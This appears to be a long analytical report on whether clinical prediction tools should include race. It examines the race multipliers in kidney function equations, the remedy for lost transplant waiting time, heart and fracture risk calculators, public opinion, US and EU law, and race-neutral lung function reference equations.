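Suppose a clinic has perfect data on poverty and labels the top quarter of each group, 250 people, "high risk". In group A, all 250 can be poor, but group B has only 100 poor people, so the other 150 labelled there are not poor.

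| Label | Actual risk in group A | Actual risk in group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (250 people in each group) | 20% | 11% |
| Lower risk (750 people in each group) | 8% | 5% |

The distributions are now equal, but "high risk" means something different in each group, and 150 poor members of group A have the wrong label. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a third criterion, separation, which requires equal error rates. It also conflicts with the other two. If the clinic labels every poor person high risk, it catches 73 percent of the cases in group A and 31 percent in group B, even though race plays no part in the decision or the disease.

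For most medical decisions, calibration is the more useful of the two, because a doctor needs to know what a score implies for the patient. But even a poor model can be calibrated. The race-only model at the beginning was calibrated within groups, yet wrong about every individual. Calibration is also only as reliable as the label it is measured against, as in the diabetes example.

### The race multiplier in kidney equations

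Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the creatinine in a blood sample. High creatinine suggests weak kidneys, but muscular people produce more creatinine even when their kidneys are healthy.

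From 1999, the standard American equation for kidney function multiplied the estimate by 1.210 if the patient was Black, and a 2009 replacement used 1.159, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) explain in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* that researchers derived the second number from ten pooled studies in which patients had both a creatinine test and a direct measurement of kidney function. The researchers used stepwise regression, which keeps whichever variables improve the prediction, and race was one of them. The multiplier was therefore a race term like those in the earlier sections, and laboratories applied it to millions of people.

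The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, a defence of the multiplier, cites a national survey in which muscle mass was on average 11 percent higher among Black Americans than White Americans. A British paper, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, says that nobody has formally studied the claim. That seems too strong given the survey. The paper also reports that in a large American kidney study, adding measures of body composition to the equation cut the correction for race from 20 percent to 3.3 percent. It cites another study in which creatinine did not differ by ethnicity among British women who had recently given birth, although the researchers did not measure GFR.

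Genes may also contribute. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to variants of a gene that the body uses to make creatine, which muscles break down into creatinine.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) calls the original reasoning a "false theory about differences in creatinine levels". That goes further than the evidence, because American studies do find higher average creatinine in Black patients with the same measured GFR. Using that average to justify a fixed multiplier for every Black patient was the weak step. The multiplier raised the GFR estimate for a slight Black woman but not for a White bodybuilder. If body composition explains most of the difference, a clinic could measure it instead of using race.

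Researchers have also disagreed about whether the multiplier made the estimates less accurate. Zelnick and colleagues found that among Black patients with a measured GFR below 45, the 2009 equation was more accurate without it. *Analysis of Estimated and Measured Glomerular Filtration Rates* attributes this result to how they chose the patients. Patients picked for a low measurement are more likely to have one that fell below the estimate by chance, so almost any equation will appear to overestimate their GFR. The same apparent overestimate turned up in non-Black patients chosen the same way. Among Black patients chosen for a low estimate instead, the equation with the multiplier had no bias.

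### The 2021 replacement and its errors

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which spent ten months comparing alternatives. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's six criteria, which included accuracy against measured GFR, the availability of the tests and the consequences for care. The simplest alternative was to delete the multiplier. Deleting it lowers Black patients' estimates by about 14 percent, as *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* notes. The task force instead recommended a new equation, which researchers had refitted from scratch without race.

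Inker and colleagues (2021) tested the alternatives in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
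| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Refitting roughly halved the error that deletion would have caused for Black patients and shifted the rest to other patients. The gap between the two groups' average errors hardly changed, from 7.6 units after deletion to 7.5 after refitting. At a given estimate, Black patients therefore still have somewhat better kidney function on average than other patients. Dropping race in the poverty example similarly left one group's estimated risk too low and the other's too high. With the multiplier, the gap was 3.2 units in the opposite direction.

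Whether this exchange is fair depends on what a low estimate leads to. It can get a patient referred to a specialist sooner, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug that the kidneys clear. The new equation also lowered the estimated number of adults with chronic kidney disease from 29.6 million to 26.9 million, because most Americans' estimates rose slightly, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*.

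Countries have made different choices. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring, reports that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation, but without a separate result for Black patients. If the errors found in the United States also occur in Europe, this choice favours accuracy for the majority over accuracy for Black Europeans. Even in the United States, health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly, according to *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026).

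Testing for cystatin C as well as creatinine could remove much of the dilemma. Cystatin C is a protein whose blood level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. A 2024 meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations using both substances had the same average error, 1.8 units, in Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants is uncertain (its interval spans almost nine units), and the cystatin C test costs more and is less widely available. Still, it is the clearest example of paying for a better measurement, an option that developers tend to overlook.

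### Giving back lost time on the transplant list

The old multiplier affected who received a kidney transplant. Patients in the United States can start to accumulate waiting time once their GFR falls to 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, and waiting time helps determine priority. Suppose a patient's estimate was 18 before the multiplier. If the patient was Black, the 2009 equation raised it to 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so they could not yet start accumulating waiting time.

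In 2022 the national transplant network required race-neutral estimates for new registrations. In 2023 it made hospitals search the records of Black patients already on their lists and credit them with the waiting time they would have gained without the multiplier. Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results in a database of 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. HCPLive's summary reports that 21,119 people received credit, with a median of 1.7 years each. When the policy took effect, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (interval 3.5 to 7.0). The rate for other candidates did not change significantly.

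The rate for Black candidates then declined by 0.1 per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for everyone else declined equally fast, so the decline does not mean the benefit wore off. Because the study compares trends before and after a policy, something else that happened in 2023 could have contributed to the benefit, but it would have had to affect Black candidates alone.

By June 2025, 7,484 of the people with credit had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Most Black candidates received no credit. Some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, so the multiplier had never delayed them. Others could not prove that it had. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital, of whom 109 received credit and 104 had no suitable laboratory results on file. Lead author Rohan Khazanchi suggests that some centres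 also had more staff to search old records. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* adds that the policy addressed only the harm from the equation and that Black patients still face other barriers to a transplant.

The network could find the people it had delayed only because their records listed their race. A developer who deletes race from the dataset as well as the formula cannot make this kind of repair.

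### Heart disease, surgery and fractures

American doctors used to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke with separate equations for Black and White people. The American Heart Association's 2023 PREVENT equations leave race out. They use age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, smoking and kidney function, and a doctor can add a deprivation index based on the patient's postcode. Measured causes therefore partly replace race in the prediction. But the index is an area average, with the weaknesses already described.

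Britain, by contrast, uses ethnicity as an input. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2017) describes the calculator that the National Health Service uses, which includes both a postcode-based deprivation score and nine ethnic categories. Given the same deprivation score and clinical results, it assigns a higher risk to people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi descent than to White people, and a lower risk to people of Black African, Black Caribbean and Chinese descent.

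Each country's data help explain its choice. QRISK's separate South Asian categories capture a high risk that a single "Asian" category would dilute. The older American equations usually gave Black patients a higher risk than White patients with the same test results, while QRISK does the opposite. People of African descent live in both countries, so this reversal makes it hard to believe that either coefficient measures a fixed biological trait.

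The two societies that kept race produce calculators for chest surgery and osteoporotic fractures. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that both feared removing race would make predictions less accurate, disproportionately for underserved groups. The surgical calculator generally gives Black patients a higher risk of dying or having complications. This may help a patient decide whether to have an operation, but using the same figure to grade hospitals is more troubling. If a hospital treated its Black patients badly, more of them would die, but the race term would raise the number of deaths the graders expected and so excuse some of them.

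The American version of FRAX, a fracture risk calculator, gives Black, Hispanic and Asian patients a lower risk than White patients with the same bone density and history, so they must be frailer to qualify for treatment. Hip fractures almost always bring people to hospital, so records of them depend less on access to care than most labels do. This makes it more likely that the recorded difference is real, whatever its cause. Specialists remain divided, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi count a task force of the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research among the groups that have recommended revising or removing the adjustment for race.

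### The argument for using anything that predicts risk

In *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, the economist Manski (2022) argues that a doctor who wants the best result for each patient should use every available fact that improves the prediction, including race. In his view, it doesn't matter whether race predicts illness because of genes, poverty or pollution, since the patient's risk and best treatment are the same in each case. *Use of race in clinical algorithms* (Basu, 2023) also defends race as an input for some purposes. Zink and colleagues' finding that race can compensate for unreliable family histories also supports including it.

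This argument is correct but incomplete. Ignoring a real difference in risk leaves some people untreated who would benefit, and in the poverty example most of them are in the poorer group. We also need to know how much they lose.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of leaving race out of risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The models without race were clearly miscalibrated, but the loss to patients was smaller than one might expect. Most patients would have received the same recommendation either way, and those whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where treatment does only slightly more good than harm.

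For example, suppose a drug prevents a quarter of the cases of a disease, and its side effects are as bad as a 2 percent risk of getting it, so it is worth taking if a person's risk is above 8 percent. Someone with a true risk of 9 percent and a predicted risk of 7 percent won't get the drug, and will lose a net benefit of 9% × 0.25 − 2% = 0.25 percentage points. Someone with a true risk of 20 percent and a predicted risk of 15 percent will still get the drug, and so will lose nothing.

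The loss can be much greater when treatment is scarce. If a clinic has one place and gives it to a person with a 12 percent risk instead of one with a 20 percent risk, the loss is 8 × 0.25 = 2 percentage points, eight times as much.

Critics make three main replies to the argument for keeping race:

- It can treat social harm as fixed, and so prolong it. KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) describes a calculator that gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, which led doctors to perform more caesareans on them. Women who never attempt a vaginal birth cannot prove the prediction wrong.
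- The categories are crude. A single "Black" category covers the grandchildren of sharecroppers and the children of Nigerian surgeons.
- It travels badly, as the reversal between American and British heart equations suggests.

The first reply rules out some uses of race but not all, because a race term that gives a disadvantaged group more screening may reduce the harm it reflects. The other two replies are reasons to expect error, which a developer can measure by testing the model on local patients. None of the three replies shows that a model without race will be more accurate, and Manski's argument does not show that a small gain in accuracy is worth the risk that doctors will think about their patients in racial terms.

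### What the public thinks

Medical societies removed race from their equations with little evidence about what patients wanted. Adibi and Sadatsafavi review the surveys that have appeared since. In one, Adibi and other colleagues questioned 994 adults in 43 countries, with roughly equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator | 75.3% |
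| Comfortable with it if the provider explains why | 87.9% |
| Comfortable with a postcode in a clinical calculator | 47.1% |
| Agree that clinical decisions should never use race or ethnicity | 12.8% |

Given the low figure for postcodes, a deprivation index may not be a more acceptable substitute for race. Between 22 and 43 percent of respondents, depending on the calculator, did not see themselves in any of the categories offered.

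Diao and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,750 American adults and found that 79.8 percent preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, while 20.1 percent preferred to exclude race. The wording may have raised support for including race, since "all available information" sounds like better care. Specialists seem to prefer leaving race out, at least for lung function. In another survey, of 66 American lung doctors, 64 percent recommended race-averaged equations and 9 percent recommended race-specific ones. Members of the public in the 43-country survey slightly favoured the race-specific version (40.0 to 28.2 percent).

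These results make it hard to defend removing race on the grounds that patients demand it. They also suggest that developers should disclose when a model uses race. But they do not settle whether a developer should include it, because most people have not had to consider how a race term arises or how it might harm them.

### The law in late 2026

The most specific American rule comes under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, forbids discrimination through such tools. Hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations must also make reasonable, ongoing efforts to find tools that use race as an input and to reduce the risk that those tools cause discrimination. The American College of Radiology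 says they had to comply by 1 May 2025.

The rule applies to paper flowcharts as well as neural networks, because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines a tool as any automated or non-automated method that supports clinical decisions. The rule does not ban race as an input, but National Law Review reports that HHS thinks using it can contribute to discrimination and poorer care. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* explains that the duty falls on the organisation that uses a tool, not the company that built it. Developers should therefore expect customers to ask whether a model uses race and why.

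Federal policy has since moved away from regulating unequal results. A court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity, but the other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026). In July 2026, HHS changed a separate set of rules, under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, to prohibit only intentional discrimination. Previously, a neutral practice could violate them if it harmed one racial group more than others. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

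LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, says the change applies only to Title VI. It also notes that HHS removed a provision that had let organisations give special consideration to race when trying to reach groups they had not served adequately. Organisations therefore now have less legal protection if a model that directs extra help to patients uses a race term to raise one group's priority. It is unclear how the July change will affect enforcement of Section 1557, which refers to Title VI.

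States have tried to add their own rules. KFF reports that a 2024 Colorado law would require health care providers and insurers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but that legal challenges have delayed it. In January 2026, the Justice Department created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

Under the European Union's main rule, the AI Act of 2024, most AI that needs independent approval as a medical device counts as high-risk, and its developers must examine their training data for bias. The Act also lets them process data on race or ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. European privacy law otherwise heavily restricts the use of such data. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) briefly maps American practices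 to the Act and gives criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model.

### Match the choice to the use

Whatever the model is for, a developer can begin with the same steps:

1. Write down what a high score gets the patient, and who is worse off if the score is too high or too low.
2. Fit the model with race, without race, and with the best available measures of what race might represent.
3. Compare each version's predictions with actual outcomes in every group, using a label that has passed the earlier checks.
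4. Count the patients whose treatment would change between versions, and estimate how much they would gain or lose.

If measured causes make the race term unnecessary, the developer should use them as inputs and keep race only for checking the model. Otherwise, whether to include race depends on the model's purpose.

A doctor diagnosing or treating one patient needs a fact about that person's body, so the best alternative to race is usually a better test, such as cystatin C for kidney function or a genetic test for APOL1. Where no such test exists, using race can be justified if it clearly improves calibration and changes important decisions. If it affects only a few patients near the decision threshold, a simpler model without race is probably better. A formula should not treat a group's poor average as normal for that group unless there is good evidence that the average is harmless.

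**Rationing.** When patients compete for a scarce treatment, such as a kidney transplant, every change to the model raises some patients' priority and lowers others'. Accuracy and scrutiny therefore both matter more. A developer should list who would gain and lose a place under each version of the model. If a race term lowers a disadvantaged group's priority, the developer should require either the kind of evidence this report sets out for calling a race effect biological or a direct measurement that confirms the difference. If the term lowers their priority because they tend to do worse after treatment, it may penalise them for having received worse care.

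**Allocation of help.** Programmes that offer extra nursing, screening or social support are meant to reach people in need, so the serious error is to miss them. Whether a difference in risk is social matters less here, because social disadvantage is often the reason for the programme. The developer should first change the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, because this needs no race input. The developer should then add direct measures of need, such as missed appointments or trouble paying for food. If the model still underpredicts need in one group, a race term can correct this, but in the United States the organisation should take legal advice first.

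## A worked case of lung function equations

Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. The person takes a deep breath and blows hard into a machine, which records the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1) and the total volume (FVC). Suppose a six-foot-tall, 40-year-old man blows out 3.5 litres in the first second. That figure is hard to interpret by itself because lung volume rises with height and falls with age.

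A doctor compares the measured volume with a reference value, which an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. In an example from PNHP, an American doctors' organisation, a man's measurement of 3.5 litres is 91 percent of the reference value if he is Black and 78 percent if he is White. Doctors usually count 80 to 120 percent as normal, so the same measurement is classed as normal if he is Black and low if he is White. The percentages imply reference values of about 3.85 and 4.49 litres.

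Many laboratories use a lower limit of normal instead of a percentage. Five percent of healthy people in the reference population fall below this limit and are therefore classed as abnormal. If volumes follow a bell curve, the limit lies 1.645 standard deviations below the average. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a patient is above or below the average, and a score below −1.645 counts as abnormal.

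### From Cartwright to GLI-Global

Adibi and Sadatsafavi trace how race entered these results. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who defended slavery, was the first to report spirometry by race. He claimed that Black people's lungs had a 20 percent "deficiency". After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould reported that Black Union soldiers had 4 to 12 percent less lung capacity on average than White ones.

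The modern correction dates from 1974, when Rossiter and Weill compared Black and White asbestos workers and proposed a factor of 1.132, which lowered the volume expected of a Black man by about 12 percent. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, point out that Rossiter and Weill studied only 244 men and emphasised biological explanations such as chest size. Rossiter and Weill thought social factors might be unimportant because researchers found the racial difference so consistently. This argument is weak because social causes would also produce a consistent difference if Black people were poorer wherever researchers looked.

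In a 1990 survey of 181 laboratories in the United States and Canada, 53 percent made no correction for race. Race-specific equations based on a national survey followed in 1999, and the American and European lung societies began to recommend such equations in 2005. In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published separate equations for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, with an average for everyone else.

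In 2022 GLI researchers produced a single race-averaged equation, GLI-Global. It uses the same data as the 2012 equations, weighted so that each of the four groups counts equally. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that "race neutral" refers to how a doctor selects the equation, not to how the equation was made. The American Thoracic Society (2023) moved away from race-specific equations out of concern that they could mask the effects of unequal exposures.

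### How a reference equation can hide harm

Reference equations come from people who do not smoke and have no diagnosed lung disease, but who may have grown up with dirty air, damp housing or repeated chest infections. A researcher quoted in Northwestern University's *Gold standard lung function test misses lung disease in many Black U.S* (2022) makes this point about the "healthy" populations of the past. "Healthy" is in effect the label here, and its accuracy depends on how people were judged to be healthy.

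Suppose that in clean conditions everyone of a certain age, sex and height would average 4.0 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Group B has clean air, but childhood pollution lowers each group A member's lung function by 0.4 litres, so group A averages 3.6. The table shows the results under three possible norms, using the same standard deviation for each.

| Norm | Lower limit | Group A below the limit | Group B below the limit |
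|---|---|---|---|
| Separate norms | A 2.78 litres, B 3.18 litres | 5% | 5% |
| Average of the two norms | 2.98 litres | 11% | 2% |
| Group B's norm for everyone | 3.18 litres | 20% | 5% |

With separate norms, the groups have the same share of abnormal results, although every member of group A has lost a tenth of their lung volume. A person who blows out 3.0 litres gets a normal result in group A and an abnormal one in group B.

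Suppose instead that the air is equally clean for both groups, and that members of group A have smaller lungs only because they have shorter trunks. Every number in the table would be the same, but the separate norms would be right, and group B's norm would label 20 percent of group A abnormal, though its members are healthy. Spirometry results alone cannot show which explanation is true.

### The share of the gap that an equation treats as social

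Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe the problem with a simple model:

measured lung function = ideal lung function − loss from social and environmental exposures

social share = (average loss in group A − average loss in group B) / (average lung function in group B − average lung function in group A)

The share is 1 if unequal exposure explains the whole gap and 0 if it explains none of it. Nobody can observe ideal lung function, so this share is unknown. But it is possible to calculate what the share would have to be for an averaged norm to be correct:

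implicit social share = (averaged norm − group A's norm) / (group B's norm − group A's norm)

In the invented example, this is (3.8 − 3.6) / (4.0 − 3.6), or 50 percent. To estimate it for GLI-Global, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used a national survey of 9,878 American adults. They moved the 2012 norm for Black people towards the norm for White people in steps, and the z-scores best matched those from GLI-Global at 62.1 percent of the way. For Asian adults, the figure was 38.5 percent.

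For the six-foot man, a norm 62 percent of the way from 3.85 to 4.49 litres is about 4.24 litres. His 3.5 litres would be 82 percent of that, just inside the normal range. If he were Black and had blown out 3.3 litres, his result would have dropped from 86 to 78 percent of the reference value and been classed as abnormal.

The 62 percent figure results from the decision to give four groups equal weight, and is not an estimate of how much harm poverty or pollution did. Two of those groups are Asian, so the norm for a Black patient depends partly on the lungs of Asian volunteers. The racial labels in the data are also poor, because some researchers assigned one race to everyone at a study site.

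Adibi and other colleagues had earlier estimated from survey data that social determinants account for 26.3 percent of the gap in FEV1 between Black and White American adults, and 6.6 percent of the gap between Asian and White adults. GLI-Global therefore treats much more of each gap as social than this evidence supports.

The 26.3 percent figure is also inexact. It covers only what the survey measured, and poorly measured social variables tend to make the estimate too low, as the unreliable poverty flag did. The estimate could also be too high if poor lung function had reduced people's earnings, or if a social variable such as country of birth partly stood in for ancestry.

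Even an equation with an implicit share of 100 percent would compare Black patients with the White norm, which does not represent ideal lungs because it comes from people who have also breathed polluted air.

### Body measurements explain more than income

A better equation might replace race with the factors race stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) looked for candidates in data on 159,893 people aged 40 to 80 who had never smoked and had no known lung disease or symptoms. Of these, 156,526 came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and 3,367 from American national surveys. The researchers measured the racial gap in FVC after adjusting for age and sex, then added other variables one at a time.

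| | UK Biobank | American surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and White participants | 871 ml | 687 ml |
| Explained by standing height | 17% | 5% |
| Explained by adding sitting height | 8% | 26% |
| Still unexplained | about 75% | about 70% |

Once these body measurements were in the model, income, education, immigration status, smoke and air pollution explained almost no more of the racial differences. When the researchers left the body measurements out, social variables explained 6 to 8 percent of the differences in the British data and 10 to 38 percent in the American data. Exposure variables such as household smoke and fine particles still did not explain the differences.

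Sitting height matters because the lungs are in the trunk. In the American surveys, Black and White participants were almost equally tall (167.1 and 166.7 centimetres), but Black participants' sitting height was 2.3 centimetres less. An equation that includes only standing height will predict too much air for a person with long legs and a short trunk.

The American figure of 26 percent needs some caution because the 2007–2008 survey lacked sitting heights, so Shah and colleagues predicted them with a model that used race as one of its inputs. For those participants, adding sitting height to the regression partly meant adding race. In UK Biobank, which measured sitting height directly, sitting height explained only 8 percent.

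Shah and colleagues then built an equation that used sitting height and waist circumference but not race. Its average error for Black participants was 13 percent lower than GLI-Global's in the British data and 24 percent lower in the American data. This is promising, but greater accuracy does not always improve a reference equation. People with larger waists had lower lung volumes, so an equation that includes waist circumference may treat a loss caused by obesity as normal. Shah and colleagues also warn that if the "healthy" participants had undetected disease, an equation that fit their results more closely would treat poor health as normal.

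Immigration status is a clearer example of a misleading improvement. Adding it to the equation reduced the average error for Black participants in Britain from 0.65 to 0.51 litres. But 70 percent of the Black participants there were immigrants, compared with 4 percent of the White participants, so the variable was probably a proxy for race. In the American data, adding it did not reduce the error for Black participants, and it raised the average error for Hispanic participants from 0.38 to 0.55 litres.

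### Inherited build, childhood conditions or lifetime exposure

An obvious interpretation of the sitting height result is that body proportions differ between populations for mostly inherited and harmless reasons. If so, a norm should allow for trunk length as it allows for height. One small study fits the idea that groups can differ in lung volume without a large difference in upbringing. *Explaining ethnic disparities in lung function among young adults* (Saad, Patel and colleagues, 2017) compared White and South Asian British university students whose parents had similar social status and whose birth weights did not differ. The two groups still differed in FVC. But the study had only 112 students, none of them Black, and parents' social status is a rough guide to the quality of the air a child breathed.

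Childhood conditions could also shape the body. *Indices of Childhood Socioeconomic Status and Dysanapsis among Older Adults* describes socioeconomic status as a known predictor of early growth and lung function. If childhood hardship shortened people's trunks, sitting height would be a mediator between hardship and lung function, and adjusting for it would hide some of the harm from hardship. Shah and colleagues accept that body measurements may already reflect past exposures.

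This is a less convincing explanation of the pattern they found. Poor nutrition in early childhood usually stunts the legs more than the trunk, whereas the Black participants had relatively long legs. Deprivation could still have made their lungs smaller without changing their body proportions, in which case its effect would be part of the 70 to 75 percent that remains unexplained.

The third possibility is lifetime exposure. A 60-year-old's present income does not show whether they grew up beside a motorway or spent 20 years in a dusty factory. *Environmental justice index and prevalence of asthma and COPD in US neighborhoods* cites research that followed American adults for 20 years. Those who lived in deprived neighbourhoods between ages 28 and 40 lost lung function faster, regardless of their own socioeconomic status and smoking. This is good evidence that past surroundings affect the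 lungs in ways that a person's own income doesn't reflect. It doesn't show how much of the racial gap those surroundings cause, and some of the gap may already exist by age 28.

Specialists have become more open to an explanation that combines genetic and environmental factors. *Is lung function in a race against time?* (Cooper and Stanojevic, 2024) attributed differences in lung function between populations to many exposures over the life course. Replying to a critic in *Author Reply* (2026), Cooper and Stanojevic agreed that shared genetic and environmental factors may both explain some of the differences.

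The mixed explanation fits the evidence best. Body build probably accounts for a modest part of the gap in lung function between Black and White people, and most of the gap has no established cause. The weak results for current income and pollution are poor evidence that the rest is inborn. Researchers could learn much more by measuring children's sitting height, lung function and exposure to air pollution every few years. If children with the same sitting height started out with similar lung function and then diverged where the air was more polluted, pollution would be the likely cause.

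### Who gains and who loses

Doctors and employers have to choose a norm while the cause is still unsettled. In 2024, American researchers projected what would happen if the United States replaced the 2012 race-specific equations with GLI-Global. The table gives the main changes for Black and White people. "Non-obstructive impairment" means low lung volume without the blocked airflow typical of asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

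| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of non-obstructive impairment | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe rating for work-related impairment | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Unfit for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability pay, per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

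The firefighting figures cover all working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters, so they measure how many people would cross the threshold, not how many would lose a job.

Hospital records also show large shifts in diagnosis. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* found that GLI-Global raised the number of Black patients with restriction, a pattern of low lung volume, by nearly 40 percent. In a similar study of 24,630 children and young adults, reported by Vanderbilt University Medical Center, normal results fell by 19.5 percent among Black patients and rose by 7.3 percent among White patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, which covered a hospital that serves many poor patients, also found the larger increase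 in abnormal results among Black patients. That study's "Black" category combined Americans whose families had lived in the country for generations with recent African and Caribbean immigrants, and technicians had guessed some patients' race.

A new diagnosis can help a patient get useful treatment, but it can also rule treatment out. Surgeons may refuse to remove part of a lung if they think the patient would have too little lung function afterward. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons were less likely to recommend an operation for Black patients with lung cancer when they saw race-neutral lung function results. Forgoing surgery might spare some of those patients dangerous complications but cause others to miss a cure.

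Using the White norm for everyone would go further than GLI-Global and could label almost 40 percent of African American adults as having reduced lung function, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. The paper suggests that many of them would have no lung disease, although past exposures may have reduced their lung volume. Doctors may have no treatment for that loss.

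Race adjustment has also both helped and hurt Black workers. In 1978, federal rules on cotton dust required a race-specific factor so that employers would not reject Black applicants for low results. But the same kind of adjustment made it harder for Black workers to prove that a job had damaged their lungs. In the 1990s, the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black asbestos workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit because they did not meet race-specific criteria for impairment. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

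Compensation rules have changed more slowly than hospital practice. Khazanchi and colleagues report that most American states rely on the American Medical Association's guides to rate impairment. The association's editors agreed in July 2024 to adopt GLI-Global but had not published the change a year later. Federal rules on workplace safety and veterans' benefits still required race-based equations in some programmes in July 2025. Because some workers would lose pay under the new equation, Khazanchi and colleagues suggest accepting both kinds of equation for a limited time.

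### Why predicting deaths does not settle the choice

Researchers have tried to choose between equations by testing which one better predicts illness and death. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a 2012 study by Burney and Hooper, which found that Black and White people with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of dying. This seems to show that smaller lungs are not harmless in Black people, because if they were, a Black person should be healthier than a White person with the same FVC.

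The result could have another explanation. Black Americans die earlier for many reasons unrelated to their lungs. If their lungs were smaller but no less healthy, their risk of death at a given lung volume would be lower than White people's, but poverty would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out.

Research on children has a similar weakness. *Comparison of Race-Neutral versus Race-Specific Spirometry Equations* found that Black and Hispanic children had more asthma diagnoses and emergency visits than White children with the same z-score, and that these differences were smaller with GLI-Global's FEV1 scores. This supports using GLI-Global for children, but emergency visits also depend on housing and on whether a child has a regular doctor.

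Adibi and Sadatsafavi show how misleading such tests can be. They compared the two GLI equations with a deliberately bad one that predicts the same FEV1 for everyone, whatever their age, sex, height or race. The participants had smoked, had respiratory symptoms or had a diagnosed respiratory condition. The table shows the chance that a person who had the outcome got a worse score than a person who did not, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

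| Outcome | Race-specific (2012) | GLI-Global | Same value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The bad equation, which ignores age when setting the norm, was by far the best at predicting deaths, but it would also classify a healthy, short woman of 80 as severely impaired. Lung volume falls with age, so the equation's scores partly reflect age. This helps them predict death, because old people are more likely to die, but it doesn't show whether a person's lungs are healthy for their age.

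GLI-Global's smaller advantage over the race-specific equations could have a similar cause. Z-scores have much the same distribution in every group when each group has its own norm, but they differ by race when the norm is shared. The scores then carry information about race, so they can reflect racial differences in mortality from any cause. For wheezing and breathlessness, which are more closely related to the lungs, all three equations performed about equally well. The two GLI equations were also almost equally accurate in the 2024 projections.

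### Choose a norm for each decision

A shared norm seems the better default for diagnosis. Its false positives usually lead to more tests, while a separate norm can leave disease untreated. A doctor should still weigh a result near the limit against symptoms and scans, especially before ruling out surgery.

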